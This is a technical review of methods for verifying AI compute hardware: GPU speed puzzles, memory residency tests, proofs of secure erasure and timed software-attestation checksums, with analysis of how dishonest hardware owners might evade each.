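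Hash search needs about 73 rounds to detect TinyLlama with 1% error rates, while repeated squaring needs only one. The 7-billion-parameter model slows hash search more, so 26 rounds are enough to detect it.

The 73 rounds take 23 minutes mainly because the puzzles are hard, but the statistics depend only on the number of solutions. If each puzzle were 64 times easier, an idle T4 would find 73 solutions in about 22 seconds, and the test would separate the two cases just as well. The prover could find all the solutions for one nonce and send them together, so that network delay counts only once. The test can't be made arbitrarily short, because a GPU tries values in large batches and the test must run for many batches to measure speed accurately.

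The matrix results are harder to interpret. Monfared and colleagues give the difficulty as 10, which by their definition means 2¹⁰ = 1,024 products per solution on average. Even at its rated speed, an H100 would need more than 70 seconds for that, but they report an average of 2.26 seconds, and 1.32 seconds in another experiment with the same settings. The times also seem too regular for a random search. They all lie between roughly 2 and 5 seconds, but a search averaging 2.26 seconds would finish within half a second a fifth of the time. The experiment probably timed a fixed batch of matrix work rather than the search they describe. A fixed batch would make a better test, since luck wouldn't affect its timing.

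Monfared and colleagues leave thresholds for these tests to future work. A slow answer can have different causes, since an average of 33 seconds could come from a T4 that is also running a small model or from a slower GPU running only the puzzle.

Running puzzles continuously also interferes with legitimate work. In ten-minute runs alongside language models, all three puzzles increased power consumption and took up GPU memory, and the hash and squaring puzzles noticeably reduced the models' output. A puzzle that fills the chip leaves no room for legitimate work, but the verifier learns little about the rest of the chip if the puzzle uses only a tenth of it.

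### What a marketplace learns from a puzzle

The compute marketplace io.net interrupts work on listed devices every hour to run a hash puzzle and a memory check. Devices that pass get a blue "verified" icon, and those that fail can lose their rewards. Someone who lists a thousand fake GPUs would need enough real computing power to solve a thousand puzzles an hour, which makes this fraud expensive.

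The speed at which a machine solves a hash puzzle doesn't identify its chip. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, tried to infer GPU models from the reported speeds of 8,012 machines mining Pearl, a cryptocurrency whose puzzle consists of matrix products. The RTX 3090 and the A100 fell into the same speed band, although an A100 cost more than three times as much to rent. A memory check can separate them because the A100 has more memory. But Basu notes that an RTX 4090 running at a reduced clock speed looks the same as an RTX 5080. In general, a fast card can imitate a slower one, and several slow cards can imitate a fast one by sharing the search.

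A matrix puzzle doesn't identify the manufacturer either. Basu wrote software that solved Pearl's puzzle on four kinds of hardware. An Nvidia RTX 3090 processed 2.85 million blocks a second, an AMD MI300X 10.6 million, an Apple M2 about 22,000, and an eight-core server CPU about 1,300. The gap between GPUs and CPUs is very large, though better CPU code would narrow it. Differences between GPUs are much smaller, and software can obscure them. Another mining program ran 15% faster than Basu's on the same model of Nvidia card.

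An hourly puzzle also can't show that the chip is there for the rest of the hour. On io.net a test can take up to 15 minutes, so if tests fell at different times, a supplier could use one GPU to pass them for four listed devices. A marketplace can prevent this by testing all of a supplier's devices at the same time, but the supplier could still borrow other people's GPUs for the test.

### Puzzles that do useful work

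Provers throw away the results of all these puzzles. When Dwork and Naor proposed proof of work in 1992, they hoped that someone would find a puzzle with a useful result. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein write in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) that Bitcoin mining uses over 2% of the electricity in the United States. They propose a puzzle that a GPU can solve while multiplying matrices that its owner needs to multiply anyway.

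A prover could simply do the useful job and then solve a separate puzzle, but a cheat would skip the job and solve only the puzzle. The two have to be the same computation. The prover also has to be free to choose the matrices *A* and *B*, because they come from its own work, and it must not gain by choosing easy ones such as matrices full of zeros. Komargodski and colleagues therefore add noise:

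1. The prover derives two noise matrices, *E* and *F*, from a hash of the nonce, *A* and *B*.
2. It multiplies *A* + *E* by *B* + *F*, and hashes the intermediate results along the way.
3. If a hash falls below the target, the prover has a valid proof of work.
4. It subtracts *AF* + *E*(*B* + *F*) from the noisy product, which leaves *AB*.

If the noise were completely random, step 4 would require two more full-size multiplications, so an honest prover would do three times as much work as a cheat who didn't care about *AB*. Komargodski and colleagues reduce the work of removing the noise by building *E* from an *n* × *r* matrix and an *r* × *n* matrix, with *r* much smaller than *n*, and *F* in the same way. Making and removing the noise then takes six multiplications that each involve a thin matrix. Together they add about 12*n*²*r* operations to the 2*n*³ for the full-size multiplication.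 With *n* = 32,768 and *r* = 128, that is 2.3% more work, not counting hashing.

Noise with this structure creates a new shortcut. If *A* and *B* are all zeros, the noisy product is just *EF*, which the prover can calculate quickly from the thin matrices. The prover must therefore hash the intermediate results as well as the final product. It divides the matrices into blocks of size *r* × *r* and computes each block of the answer as a running sum of block products. Any single block of the noisy matrices looks completely random, even if *A* and *B* are zero, so there is no obvious way to skip the multiplication. However, the blocks are related to one another, and a prover might exploit that. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no prover can do so efficiently.

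In the basic scheme, the verifier repeats the whole computation. Pearl uses a version whose check takes less computation and avoids sending gigabytes of results. As Basu describes it, the miner first commits to the matrices *A* and *B* using a tree of hashes. The tree lets the miner prove later that particular rows or columns belong to the original matrices without sending the rest. When one block of the computation wins, the verifier recalculates only that block. The entries are small integers, so rounding isn't a problem.

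Komargodski and colleagues write that a cryptocurrency based on their puzzle "nearly eliminates the energy-waste of Bitcoin mining". This saving depends on miners using matrices that somebody needs multiplied, but random matrices work just as well for solving the puzzle. Basu estimates that Pearl's network has the computing power of 320,000 RTX 3090s and consumes 112 megawatts, and concludes that it produces no useful AI computation.

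Basu's evidence comes mainly from the most widely used mining program. The program file contained no names of common AI software, and GPUs running it used less than 4 gigabytes of memory, whereas Basu expects a language model to use 16 to 40. The machines in the survey all belonged to a single mining pool with about a fifth of the network's computing power, so the conclusion that nobody on the network does useful work is an extrapolation. But miners have a clear reason not to do such work, since Basu estimates that running a language model alongside would slow mining by 10–30%, and many miners already barely break even.

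Pearl may also have made useful work more expensive. After the mining program came out in May 2026, rents for cheaper GPUs on one marketplace rose by 38%, compared with 15% for data-centre GPUs, which fewer people use to mine Pearl. Basu attributes the difference to Pearl, assuming that rents for both groups would otherwise have risen equally.

Checking whether the matrices look realistic wouldn't solve the problem. A simple statistical test can distinguish a neural network's weights, which cluster around zero, from the miners' random numbers, which are spread evenly. But Basu found that random numbers drawn from a bell curve resemble the weights closely enough to pass such a test, and using them takes the miner no extra work.

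A more promising solution is for paying customers to supply the matrices. A company testing a rented GPU could do this easily, since it has its own work to run. But moving the data can become the bottleneck. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for a blockchain based on training machine-learning models, points out that the arithmetic in a matrix product grows with the cube of the matrix size while the data grows only with the square, so downloading the matrices may take longer than multiplying them. Two matrices with *N* = 32,768 and one byte per entry take 1.7 seconds to arrive over a 10-gigabit link, but an H100 can multiply them in under a tenth of a second. The customer can avoid most of this delay by using matrices that stay on the GPU, such as the weights of a model that it loads once and runs many times.

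## Tests of what is held in memory

A GPU that solves every speed puzzle on time can still keep a hidden model in its memory and resume using it afterwards. AI workloads need a lot of memory, so a verifier can limit what a machine does by controlling what its memory contains. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training such a model takes several times more.

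A memory test can show either that certain data is in a device's fast memory (a residency test) or that the device has no room left for anything else (a proof of secure erasure). In both, the verifier asks for data that the prover should have stored. To show that no room is left, the verifier must also use data that cannot be compressed and know how much memory the device has.

### Why a full memory has no room

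Suppose the verifier sends *K* random bits and the prover uses only *M* bits of memory to store them, where *M* is less than *K*. The data can take 2^*K* different values, but the memory has only 2^*M* possible states, and each state can represent only one value. The prover can therefore recover all the data with probability at most 2^(*M*−*K*). A prover that used ten bytes (80 bits) less memory than the data requires would succeed at most about once in 10²⁴ tries.

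If the device can hold *C* bits and the prover can promptly return any of the *K* bits, at most *C* − *K* bits are free for other things. A careless verifier can still underestimate how much memory is free. If the prover chooses the data, it can generate something that looks random from a short key and store only the key. If the verifier thinks that a 96-gigabyte card has 80 gigabytes, the prover has 16 gigabytes that the verifier doesn't account for. If the prover can fetch the data from a disk or another machine before the deadline, the device's own memory could contain anything.

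A prover can still make some use of memory that is already full. Theorists study "catalytic" computation, in which a program borrows such memory, changes its contents reversibly and restores them at the end. For example, it could add an intermediate result to a stored number and subtract it later. This probably wouldn't help much with a task as large as training a model. If a challenge arrived while the contents were altered, the prover would also have to undo the changes before the deadline.

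### A residency test on an H100

Monfared and colleagues' surprise challenge, which used 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, is a residency test. For each nonce, the GPU computes Argon2 in a keyed mode that mixes the stored data into the hash. The location of each read depends on the result of the previous one, so a prover that has moved the data elsewhere can't request everything it will need in advance.

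With the data in host memory, the measured delay was about 350 milliseconds longer. At 50 gigabytes a second, the PCIe link can transfer only about 17.5 gigabytes in that time, so each challenge probably read less than a third of the data. That is enough to catch a prover who has moved all of it.

A prover who moves only a small part of the data to host memory is harder to catch. With 3 of the 60 gigabytes there, about one read in twenty would be slow, and the extra delay would shrink to roughly 18 milliseconds. Ordinary variation in network delay could hide that. Monfared and colleagues compared data entirely in HBM with data entirely in host memory, and did not measure the smallest missing part the test can detect.

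They also ran the test alongside language models of different sizes. Their GPU had 96 gigabytes of memory, and the challenge data left 36 gigabytes free. Models that used 2 and 9 gigabytes fitted in this space. A 72-billion-parameter model that used 48 gigabytes didn't, so at least 12 gigabytes of the challenge data spilled into host memory and the responses became visibly slower. The owner could have passed by keeping the challenge data in HBM and moving part of the model out, but the model would then have run much more slowly.

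The test therefore limits the size of a hidden workload but doesn't show whether one exists. Any model that fits into 36 gigabytes passes, whether or not the owner has declared it. At the compression used in the experiment, 36 gigabytes holds a model with roughly 50 billion parameters.

The test had a negligible effect on power consumption and on the models' output, because the GPU does extra work only when a challenge arrives. But the test data takes up 62.5% of the card's memory, so an owner would need about 2.7 times as many GPUs to have the same amount of usable memory. The test makes most sense for chips that are supposed to be idle, since their memory isn't otherwise in use. For a chip with a declared workload, the verifier could fill only the memory that the workload doesn't need.

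If a verifier fills only one GPU, the prover can still store data nearby. In the slow runs, the data came from host memory over PCIe. Large AI servers usually contain eight GPUs connected by NVLink, which is several times faster than PCIe, so fetching data from a neighbouring GPU would cause a much shorter delay. A verifier can prevent this by filling all eight GPUs at once with different data. The prover could still store a hidden model in the host's memory or on its disks between work sessions, and the only way to rule that out is to fill them too.

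### Proofs of secure erasure

Perito and Tsudik introduced proofs of secure erasure in 2010 for small embedded devices, according to *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024). If malware has infected a device, the owner can't trust it to install new software, so the owner first makes it overwrite everything it has stored. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory, and the device returns a checksum that depends on all of the data and on a key. The key must come last because a device that already had it could compute the checksum as the data arrived, without storing any of it.

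A second computer could also receive the data and compute the checksum for the device. Most protocols of this kind therefore assume that the device can communicate only with the verifier. Enforcing this may require a radio jammer or a metal enclosure.

Bursuc and colleagues replace the single checksum with many quick questions. The verifier divides the memory into blocks and asks for one at random in each round. The device only has to look up the block, so the deadline can be too short for a distant helper to receive the question and reply. The helper can do anything else, including rearranging the device's memory before each round. Bursuc and colleagues prove that this is no better than choosing the best contents once and keeping them, because each question is independent of the ones before.

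The chance of detection is the same as for any random sample. If 6 kilobytes of malware are hidden in a device with 100 kilobytes of memory, the malware goes undetected in each round with probability 0.94, and its chance of going undetected through 112 rounds is below one in a thousand. Reaching the same confidence that nobody has held back one gibibyte out of 130 takes about 900 rounds.

The obvious drawback is that the verifier has to send a lot of data. *Memory Wipes*, a post by Amodo Design, an engineering firm that has tried the method on AI servers, puts the memory and disks of a full rack at 500 terabytes. Sending that much random data over a 400-gigabit link takes two to three hours.

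### Filling memory from a short seed

The verifier could instead send a short seed and have the prover compute the data from it. But this data is compressible, since the prover can discard it and recompute it from the seed. The protocol then depends on making recomputation too slow.

Most simple recipes for generating the blocks fail because the prover can recompute blocks instead of storing them. If block *i* is a hash of the seed and *i*, the prover can store no blocks and compute any of them with one hash. Making each block the hash of the one before it is hardly better. The prover can free 99.9% of its memory by keeping only every thousandth block, and it can rebuild any other block with at most 999 hashes, which takes a modern processor well under a millisecond.

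Bursuc and colleagues use a more tangled pattern of dependencies, which they describe as a graph. Each node of the graph has a label, and arrows lead to it from other nodes, its parents. The label of a node *v* with parents *p*₁ to *p*ₖ is

*L*(*v*) = *h*(*v*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*ₖ)),

where *h* is a hash function that depends on the seed. The prover has to compute the parents' labels first. At the end it stores the labels of *m* particular nodes, which fill its memory, and discards the rest. The verifier then asks for stored labels at random.

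The graph's labels must be slow to recompute no matter which ones the cheat keeps. Suppose the cheat keeps any *k* labels from anywhere in the graph, with *k* less than *m*. Bursuc and colleagues call the graph (*m*, γ)-depth-robust if at least *m* − *k* of the *m* labels still lie at the end of a path of at least γ missing labels. To answer a question about one of those labels, the cheat has to compute the missing labels on the path one after another, so extra processors don't help.

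Let *q* be the number of hashes a cheat can compute before the deadline. If *q* < γ, the cheat can't rebuild those labels in time, so it passes a round with probability at most *k*/*m*, the same as if the verifier had sent truly random data and the cheat had kept *k* of the *m* blocks.

The prover also has to compute the stored labels without much extra memory, because it can't erase the space it is working in. Bursuc and colleagues designed their graph so that new labels can overwrite old ones and the working space stays small however large the memory is. In their prototype, the program and its working values take up 3.4 kilobytes. The proof for an earlier graph-based protocol could guarantee the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

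These properties require a lot of hashing. Bursuc and colleagues calculate that storing 2^*k* labels takes about 2(*k*² + *k* + 3) hashes per label. This number grows slowly with the size of the graph, from 550 for a graph with 65,536 stored labels to more than 2,100 for one with four billion.

### Wiping an AI server

Amodo Design applied this method to a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs. To fill 130 gibibytes with 32-byte labels, the prover has to store about 4.4 billion of them. If they all come from one graph, the prover has to compute 9.1 trillion labels in total. At a measured 40.9 million hashes a second, this takes about 61 hours.

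One huge graph is far more than the test needs, because γ only has to exceed *q*. Amodo Design assumes that a prover has one millisecond to answer, so

*q* = 40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900.

γ is always a power of two in this construction, and the next one up is 65,536. The prover can therefore split its memory into pieces of 65,536 labels, or two mebibytes, and use a separate graph for each. Bursuc and colleagues proved that joining separate graphs this way preserves the guarantee. They used the idea in a light version for small devices, where γ can be as low as 16 because these devices compute very few hashes before the deadline.

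Splitting cuts the hashing per stored label by almost a factor of four, and it saves far more time by letting the prover work on many graphs at once. Amodo Design estimates that wiping one compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting disks, with 32 processor threads filling the host's memory and the GPUs filling their own. The firm scaled this figure up from its H200 measurements and hasn't yet wiped a GB200. It has corrected the post once, because the original calculation left out part of the requirement that the prover store only labels that are hard to recompute, which made the wipe times wrong.

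Splitting also helps the verifier, which only has to compute the graphs it will ask about. The 130 gibibytes contain 66,560 graphs, and 900 questions involve at most 900 of them. At the same hashing speed, a single thread could compute those in 13 minutes, before or during the wipe. Asking the questions would take about a second.

The margin between *q* and γ is fairly small. A cheat whose processor computes a chain of hashes 1.6 times as fast as Amodo Design's could rebuild some missing labels in time. The verifier could set a deadline much shorter than the assumed millisecond, because reading from memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and switches in a data centre add only microseconds. A verifier who isn't sure how fast the prover's best processor is could also gain a wide safety margin by using larger graphs. By Bursuc and colleagues' formula, doubling γ adds only 12% to the hashing, and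 making it sixteen times as large adds 54%.

Amodo Design uses the hash function BLAKE3 for the GPU's memory and one built from the AES cipher for the host's memory and disks, because ordinary processors have special circuits for AES. Each function runs much faster on its own kind of chip, so a prover gains little by using the GPU to recompute the host's labels, or the host's processor to recompute the GPU's. But the AES function is of a kind that normally relies on a secret key for security, and here the prover knows the key. Bursuc and colleagues' proof assumes an ideal hash function with completely unpredictable outputs. A separate analysis is needed to determine whether the AES function is close enough to this ideal.

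The proof itself also has a gap. The simple bound of *k*/*m* applies to cheats who never guess and only compute hashes that belong to the graph. Against a cheat who may do anything, the proof in effect shortens each label from *w* bits to

*w* − log₂ *m* − log₂ *q*.

With Amodo Design's numbers, this is 256 − 32 − 15 = 209 bits, so the proof can't rule out a cheat who passes every round while keeping about 18% of the memory free, or 24 of the 130 gibibytes. Nobody has shown how to cheat this way, and Bursuc and colleagues consider the restricted cheat plausible. Longer labels would narrow the gap, and they list closing it as future work.

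### What a wipe leaves behind

The software that carries out the wipe has to stay in memory. Operating systems also make it hard for a program to fill the rest. They give each program virtual addresses, move its data to disk without notifying it, and may stop a program that takes too much memory. Amodo Design therefore built its eraser into the core of a stripped-down Linux system. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the eraser wiped over 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of memory and all of an attached disk.

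For a large server, the firm expects less than one gibibyte to escape the wipe, although it still has to find out how much space the GPU drivers need. A gibibyte is more than enough for malware or encryption keys, but it holds only about half a billion 16-bit parameters, less than 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model. A prover secretly training a large model would therefore lose its progress unless it had a copy outside the wiped machines.

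The prover has to fill all the memory at the same time. If it wiped the disks one at a time, it could move hidden data to a disk that wasn't being wiped. It could do the same with two servers if the verifier couldn't observe the connection between them. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo Design doesn't yet know how to wipe them.

Disks are the slowest part to fill. The firm tested a one-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. After about 12 gibibytes, the drive's fast cache was full and the speed fell to between 70 and 180 mebibytes a second. Filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

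Writing to several drives in parallel would help. Amodo Design also suggests looking at data centres that keep storage separate from the computing trays, so that a verifier could wipe the trays often and handle the disks another way. Memory wiping is one of several supporting defences in Cankaya's inspection scheme for AI agreements.

### Proofs of space and of sequential memory use

Cryptographers developed similar graphs for proofs of space, in which a prover shows that it has devoted a certain amount of storage to a task. Some cryptocurrencies use proofs of space instead of proof of work. The verifier needs to know that the prover has at least that much storage, but doesn't care what else is on the disk. A construction that lets a cheating prover save a tenth of the space may be good enough for this purpose, but in a proof of erasure, that tenth could hold the malware or model that the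 verifier is trying to remove.

Neither kind of proof shows that the prover has been using its memory over a period of time. In *PoSME*, Condrey (2026) proposes a test in which the stored data keeps changing. The prover fills one gibibyte from a seed and then takes 67 million steps. In each step it reads eight blocks, where the contents of each block determine the location of the next, and then overwrites one block. A prover that has discarded a block can't rebuild it from the seed alone, because it also has to repeat all the changes made since. By Condrey's estimate, a prover that stores none of the blocks has to do at least ten times as much work.

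The test takes two to three minutes on an ordinary processor, which spends over 96% of that time waiting for memory, so a faster chip gains little. A single chain of reads ran 14 to 19 times slower on GPUs than on their host computers' processors. GPUs have very high bandwidth, but each read takes a long time, and in this test each read cannot start until the previous one finishes.

*Proof of Sequential Memory Execution (PoSME)* (Condrey, 2026) is a draft specification that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in May 2026, and it expires in November. Its test is designed to support claims about how someone produced a document or image, by showing that a computer worked continuously for a certain time. The draft forbids other uses without a separate security analysis. The test is poorly suited to checking AI hardware because a laptop would pass more easily than an H100,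 and the one gibibyte it uses is about 1% of an H100's memory.

The draft also has the prover time its own steps and include the times in the proof. Real memory chips pause irregularly to refresh, so a verifier should be able to spot a special-purpose chip by its more regular times. But a dishonest prover could make up irregular times, so a verifier who wants trustworthy ones has to use its own clock.

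### Running permitted work in a full memory

A proof of erasure takes over the whole machine, so the owner can't use it during the proof. A *memory exhaustion protocol* would let the owner run one permitted program while proving that there is no room in memory for any other. Under an agreement to pause AI development, for instance, countries might want to keep using existing models while showing that they aren't training new ones.

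The simplest case is one in which the GPU may run no program other than the test. The verifier fills the GPU's memory and repeatedly asks for calculations that involve all of the data, such as its product with a fresh random vector. An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read 80 gigabytes from its memory, so if the challenges are continuous, it has no time for other work. The challenges must also be too hard for the host to answer from a copy of the data, and it isn't yet clear that a vector product meets this condition on real hardware. Multiplying matrices would favour the GPU over the host more strongly.

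Permitting a real program is much harder, because its data is not random. A prover could compress the data, or discard parts that it can easily recompute, and use the freed space for something else. One idea is to keep the program's entire memory scrambled so that it looks random to the prover. At each step, a piece of code would unscramble what it needs, do the permitted calculation and scramble the result again. The prover would have to run this code without learning how to unscramble the data.

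This requires program obfuscation, which turns a program into one that gives the same results but hides how it works. Cryptographers have proved that the ideal form is impossible for programs in general. A weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, might be enough, but it would slow the program down too much to run a language model. Nobody has proved that the scheme would be secure, even if there were enough computing power to run it. A practical version would probably have to drop support for arbitrary programs and use the structure of neural networks, which consist mostly of matrix multiplications.

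The value of such a protocol is also doubtful. If a data centre is supposed to be idle, inspectors can check that it is switched off, because running GPUs use a lot of power and give off heat. If it is supposed to run only one particular model, the countries involved could put the GPUs in a neutral place and have technicians from both sides set up each server together. Cryptography would be useful only where such arrangements are impossible, and nobody has yet described a convincing case.

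Special hardware could avoid the problem of filling memory. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a small chip under the GPU's HBM that observes everything the GPU reads and writes. The chip could report snapshots of the memory or check random parts of a declared computation while the owner kept full use of the GPU. The verifier would have to trust the chip, and manufacturers would have to build it into new GPUs, so it would not help with GPUs already in use.

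## Timed checksums that show which code ran

A proof of erasure shows that a device's memory holds the verifier's data and little else, but not which program the device will run next. Asking for a hash of that program isn't enough, because a tampered device could keep a clean copy of the original and hash the copy instead. Software attestation tries to make this substitution slow enough to detect. The device runs a short program that computes a checksum over its own instructions and a nonce, and the verifier times the answer. The designers make the program so efficient that tampering should make the checksum either wrong or late.

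The device needs no secret key, so the method works on hardware that has none, and attackers have no key to steal. But it works only if the verifier knows how fast the honest program runs and nobody can run a dishonest one as fast.

### Inside the loop

Pioneer, which Seshadri and colleagues built in 2005 for a Pentium 4 Xeon processor, shows how such a program works. It repeats a short loop 2.5 million times. On each pass, the processor:

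1. generates the next number in a pseudorandom sequence that starts from the nonce;
2. reads one word of the program's own code from a pseudorandom location;
3. mixes that word, the pseudorandom number and some of the processor's internal state into the checksum;
4. rotates the bits of part of the checksum;
5. jumps to one of four blocks of code, which the checksum selects, for the next pass.

The random reads slow down malware that tries to hide its changes. If malware has altered ten words of the program and stored the originals elsewhere, it has to supply the original whenever the loop reads an altered word. It could work out beforehand which reads to redirect if they came in a fixed order, but the order is unpredictable, so it has to check the address on every pass. This adds a small delay to each of the 2.5 million passes.

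Random reads could also miss a word. If the program has *n* words, *c* × *n* × ln *n* reads miss at least one of them with probability at most *n*^(1−*c*). For 1,000 words and *c* = 3, about 21,000 reads bring this probability below one in a million. Pioneer's code fits into a 16-kilobyte cache, so 2.5 million reads are far more than enough.

The calculation also has to happen in a strict order. If it consisted only of additions, a cheat could split them into groups and compute several groups at once. Pioneer alternates additions with exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit, so regrouping the steps can change the result. Take the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5. In order, 1 XOR 2 is 3, adding 3 gives 6, and 6 XOR 5 is 3. A cheat who computed 1 XOR 2 and 3 XOR 5 in parallel and added the results would get 9.

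The loop uses all sixteen of the processor's general-purpose registers, so cheating code has nowhere fast to store an extra value. The loop should also leave no gaps in which the processor could run extra instructions without taking longer. Intel doesn't publish the details needed to ensure this, so Seshadri and colleagues had to arrange the instructions by trial and error, and they didn't quite eliminate the gaps.

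The hardest trick to prevent was running an altered program while computing the checksum over a clean copy elsewhere in memory. The processor has circuits for adding an offset to an address, so redirecting the reads takes no extra time. But the offset makes the instruction that reads memory at least one byte longer, and Pioneer uses this extra length to detect the trick. About half the jumps skip the first instruction of a block and land three bytes in, where the second instruction starts. If the first instruction is longer, these jumps land in the middle of it and the program crashes. The altered program therefore has to space its blocks further apart and adjust every jump address. It also has to change the read address back afterwards, because the original address goes into the checksum. These two adjustments account for the 0.6 clock cycles per pass from which Seshadri and colleagues calculated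 the length of the challenge.

Seshadri and colleagues left one version of this attack unsolved, suggesting a defence but not implementing it. The processor keeps separate tables for translating the addresses of instructions and data, and malware can load them so that the same address leads to two different places in memory.

Malware could also let the unmodified checksum loop finish and then take control with an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop and run other code. For most interrupts, the processor automatically saves its state in an area of memory called the stack. Pioneer keeps part of the checksum there, so such an interrupt overwrites that part before the device can send it. One kind of interrupt doesn't use the stack, and Seshadri and colleagues had to assume that it wouldn't occur.

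If the checksum is correct and arrives on time, the verifier can trust the small program that produced it. That program then hashes a larger program and starts it. Pioneer doesn't run the timed checksum over the larger program because ordinary programs contain predictable stretches, such as long runs of zeros, that an attacker could skip.

Seshadri and colleagues used Pioneer to check the core of a Linux system for malware every five seconds. The checks slowed three ordinary tasks by 1.5% to 3.2%. They found the only publicly known malware of this kind for that version of Linux, but malware that removed itself when a challenge arrived would have escaped detection.

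### The dispute over side effects

Pioneer came after a debate about whether software attestation could work at all. Kennell and Jamieson's 2003 system, Genuinity, mixed traces of the processor's own activity into the checksum instead of relying on a tightly packed loop. These traces came from the small, fast caches that hold recently used instructions and data, the table of recent address translations, and counts of events such as branches in the code. Altered code should leave different traces, and Kennell and Jamieson expected that a cheat would have to simulate the whole processor to get them right.

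An honest run took 7.93 seconds on a 133-megahertz Pentium. A simulator optimised for the test took 10.72 seconds on a much faster Pentium 4. Kennell and Jamieson used the simulator's time as the deadline, which gave an honest machine 35% more time than it needed.

Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004), in *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*, pointed out that a cheat can run slightly different software on a genuine processor instead of simulating one. In their reconstruction, the checksum code filled only about half of a four-kilobyte page of memory. They assumed that the rest contained zeros and put their own code there. Whenever the checksum was supposed to include a byte from that area, their code added zero instead of the byte's actual value. It also corrected the event counters for the extra instructions it had run.

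Shankar and colleagues' altered program produced the right checksum in 6.38 seconds, compared with 4.71 for the original. They described this slowdown as equal to the 35% that Genuinity allowed, but it was 35.5% and the limit was 35.2%, so the attack would narrowly have missed the deadline. The comparison is only approximate, because they reconstructed the code from its published description after Kennell and Jamieson declined to share it. They also tested it on a Pentium 4 and used only two kinds of side effect.

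A cheat could make up the difference with a faster processor. None of Genuinity's side effects depends on clock speed, so someone could claim to have a 2-gigahertz machine and use a 3-gigahertz machine from the same product line. Shankar and colleagues argued that attackers would find a way to reproduce any side effect designers added, and concluded that secure remote checks need trusted hardware.

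Kennell and Jamieson (2004), in *An analysis of proposed attacks against genuinity tests*, replied that the attacked code "did not constitute a complete genuinity test". The original test also included information about which instructions were in the Pentium's cache. The attacker's extra code would change the cache's contents, and the attacker would have to keep track of the expected contents without any spare registers. They also said that the code in every real test was newly arranged, so an attacker would have to analyse it and insert the changes before the deadline.

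Nobody in this exchange ran the attack against the original code on an original Pentium, so it remains unclear whether the attack would have worked. The stronger practical objection from Shankar and colleagues was that later Intel processors no longer let a program inspect the caches directly, and that their instruction counters varied from run to run. A verifier can't require an exact value that honest machines don't reliably produce. Kennell and Jamieson answered that a processor's internal state is finite and therefore predictable in principle. But they admitted that simulating the Pentium's branch predictor had been "harder than it was worth", and they had switched the predictor off for their own comparison.

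### Tighter loops and new attacks

Earlier in 2004, the group that later built Pioneer had published SWATT, which relied on precise timing. SWATT computes a checksum over all the memory of a small embedded device, reading it in random order. Shankar and colleagues considered SWATT's guarantees stronger than Genuinity's because such devices run at very predictable speeds. However, SWATT works only if the device cannot communicate with anyone but the verifier, and checking a large memory takes too long. Pioneer adapted the approach to PCs by timing only the checksum program.

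The SWATT group also reported a flaw in Genuinity's arithmetic. If a checksum adds whole 32-bit words, flipping the highest bit of one word changes only the highest bit of the sum, and flipping the highest bit of another word changes it back. An attacker could therefore alter the highest bit of many words and still get the right checksum half the time. Kennell and Jamieson replied that the flaw didn't apply because their code read single bytes. Pioneer avoids the problem by rotating the checksum, which moves every bit to a new position.

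In 2009, Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues attacked software attestation on embedded devices in two other ways. One attack moved malicious code out of the checked memory before the test and restored it afterwards. The other compressed the device's legitimate program to make room for malicious code, and decompressed the program when the checksum had to read it. Tightening the checksum loop doesn't stop the first attack, because the loop can run unaltered while the malicious code is outside the checked memory.

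The timing was more reliable. Kovah and colleagues detected a forgery that slowed their 2012 checksum by an average of only 1.7%. The attack they missed moved its code out of the memory being checked during the check.

In 2013, Armknecht and colleagues set out general conditions under which software attestation is secure. According to Doku and Dinda's summary, these include incompressible memory contents, idealised building blocks, and limits on how fast the prover can compute. Filling unused memory with random data helps meet the first condition. The speed limit is harder to establish because it has to cover programs that nobody has written yet.

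### A checksum that fills a GPU

SAGE applies the method to an Nvidia A100. A GPU runs many threads at once, so a checksum in a single thread would leave almost all the chip free for other work. Ivanov and colleagues run 221,184 threads, enough to fill all 108 multiprocessors, and give each multiprocessor its own nonce. The GPU then sums the threads' results.

Each read from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 clock cycles. A cheat could use this time, so the threads do arithmetic while they wait. They repeatedly shift a number's bits left or right and add the result to the original number, alternating between two kinds of arithmetic circuit to keep both busy.

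Nvidia doesn't publish the A100's native instruction format, so Ivanov and colleagues decoded it from existing programs and wrote the checksum loop by hand. Their loop ran about 230% faster than the version Nvidia's tools produced. If they had based the deadline on Nvidia's version, a cheater with the handwritten code could have used more than half the allowed time for other work.

They tested four versions:

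| Version | Average time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Time to check on an AMD or Intel processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s or 102 s |
| Basic loop with one added instruction | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s or 102 s |
| Self-modifying loop | 0.1309 s | 75% | 10 s or 47 s |
| Self-modifying loop with an inner loop | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s or 2,337 s |

Across 100 honest runs, the basic loop's running time had a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and expected about 0.5% of honest runs to exceed it. They then added a single do-nothing instruction to the loop, which originally had 428 instructions. The fastest time they report with this change is 0.4966 seconds, just above the limit. They conclude that nobody can insert even one instruction without being detected.

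That conclusion is too strong because it rests on only one reported modification. Pioneer had places where extra instructions took no extra time, and SAGE could have them too. The gap is also so small that if the GPU ran 0.3% faster than the verifier believed, the average tampered run would meet the deadline. However, a useful attack would cause a longer delay than one idle instruction, because checking addresses and redirecting reads takes several instructions.

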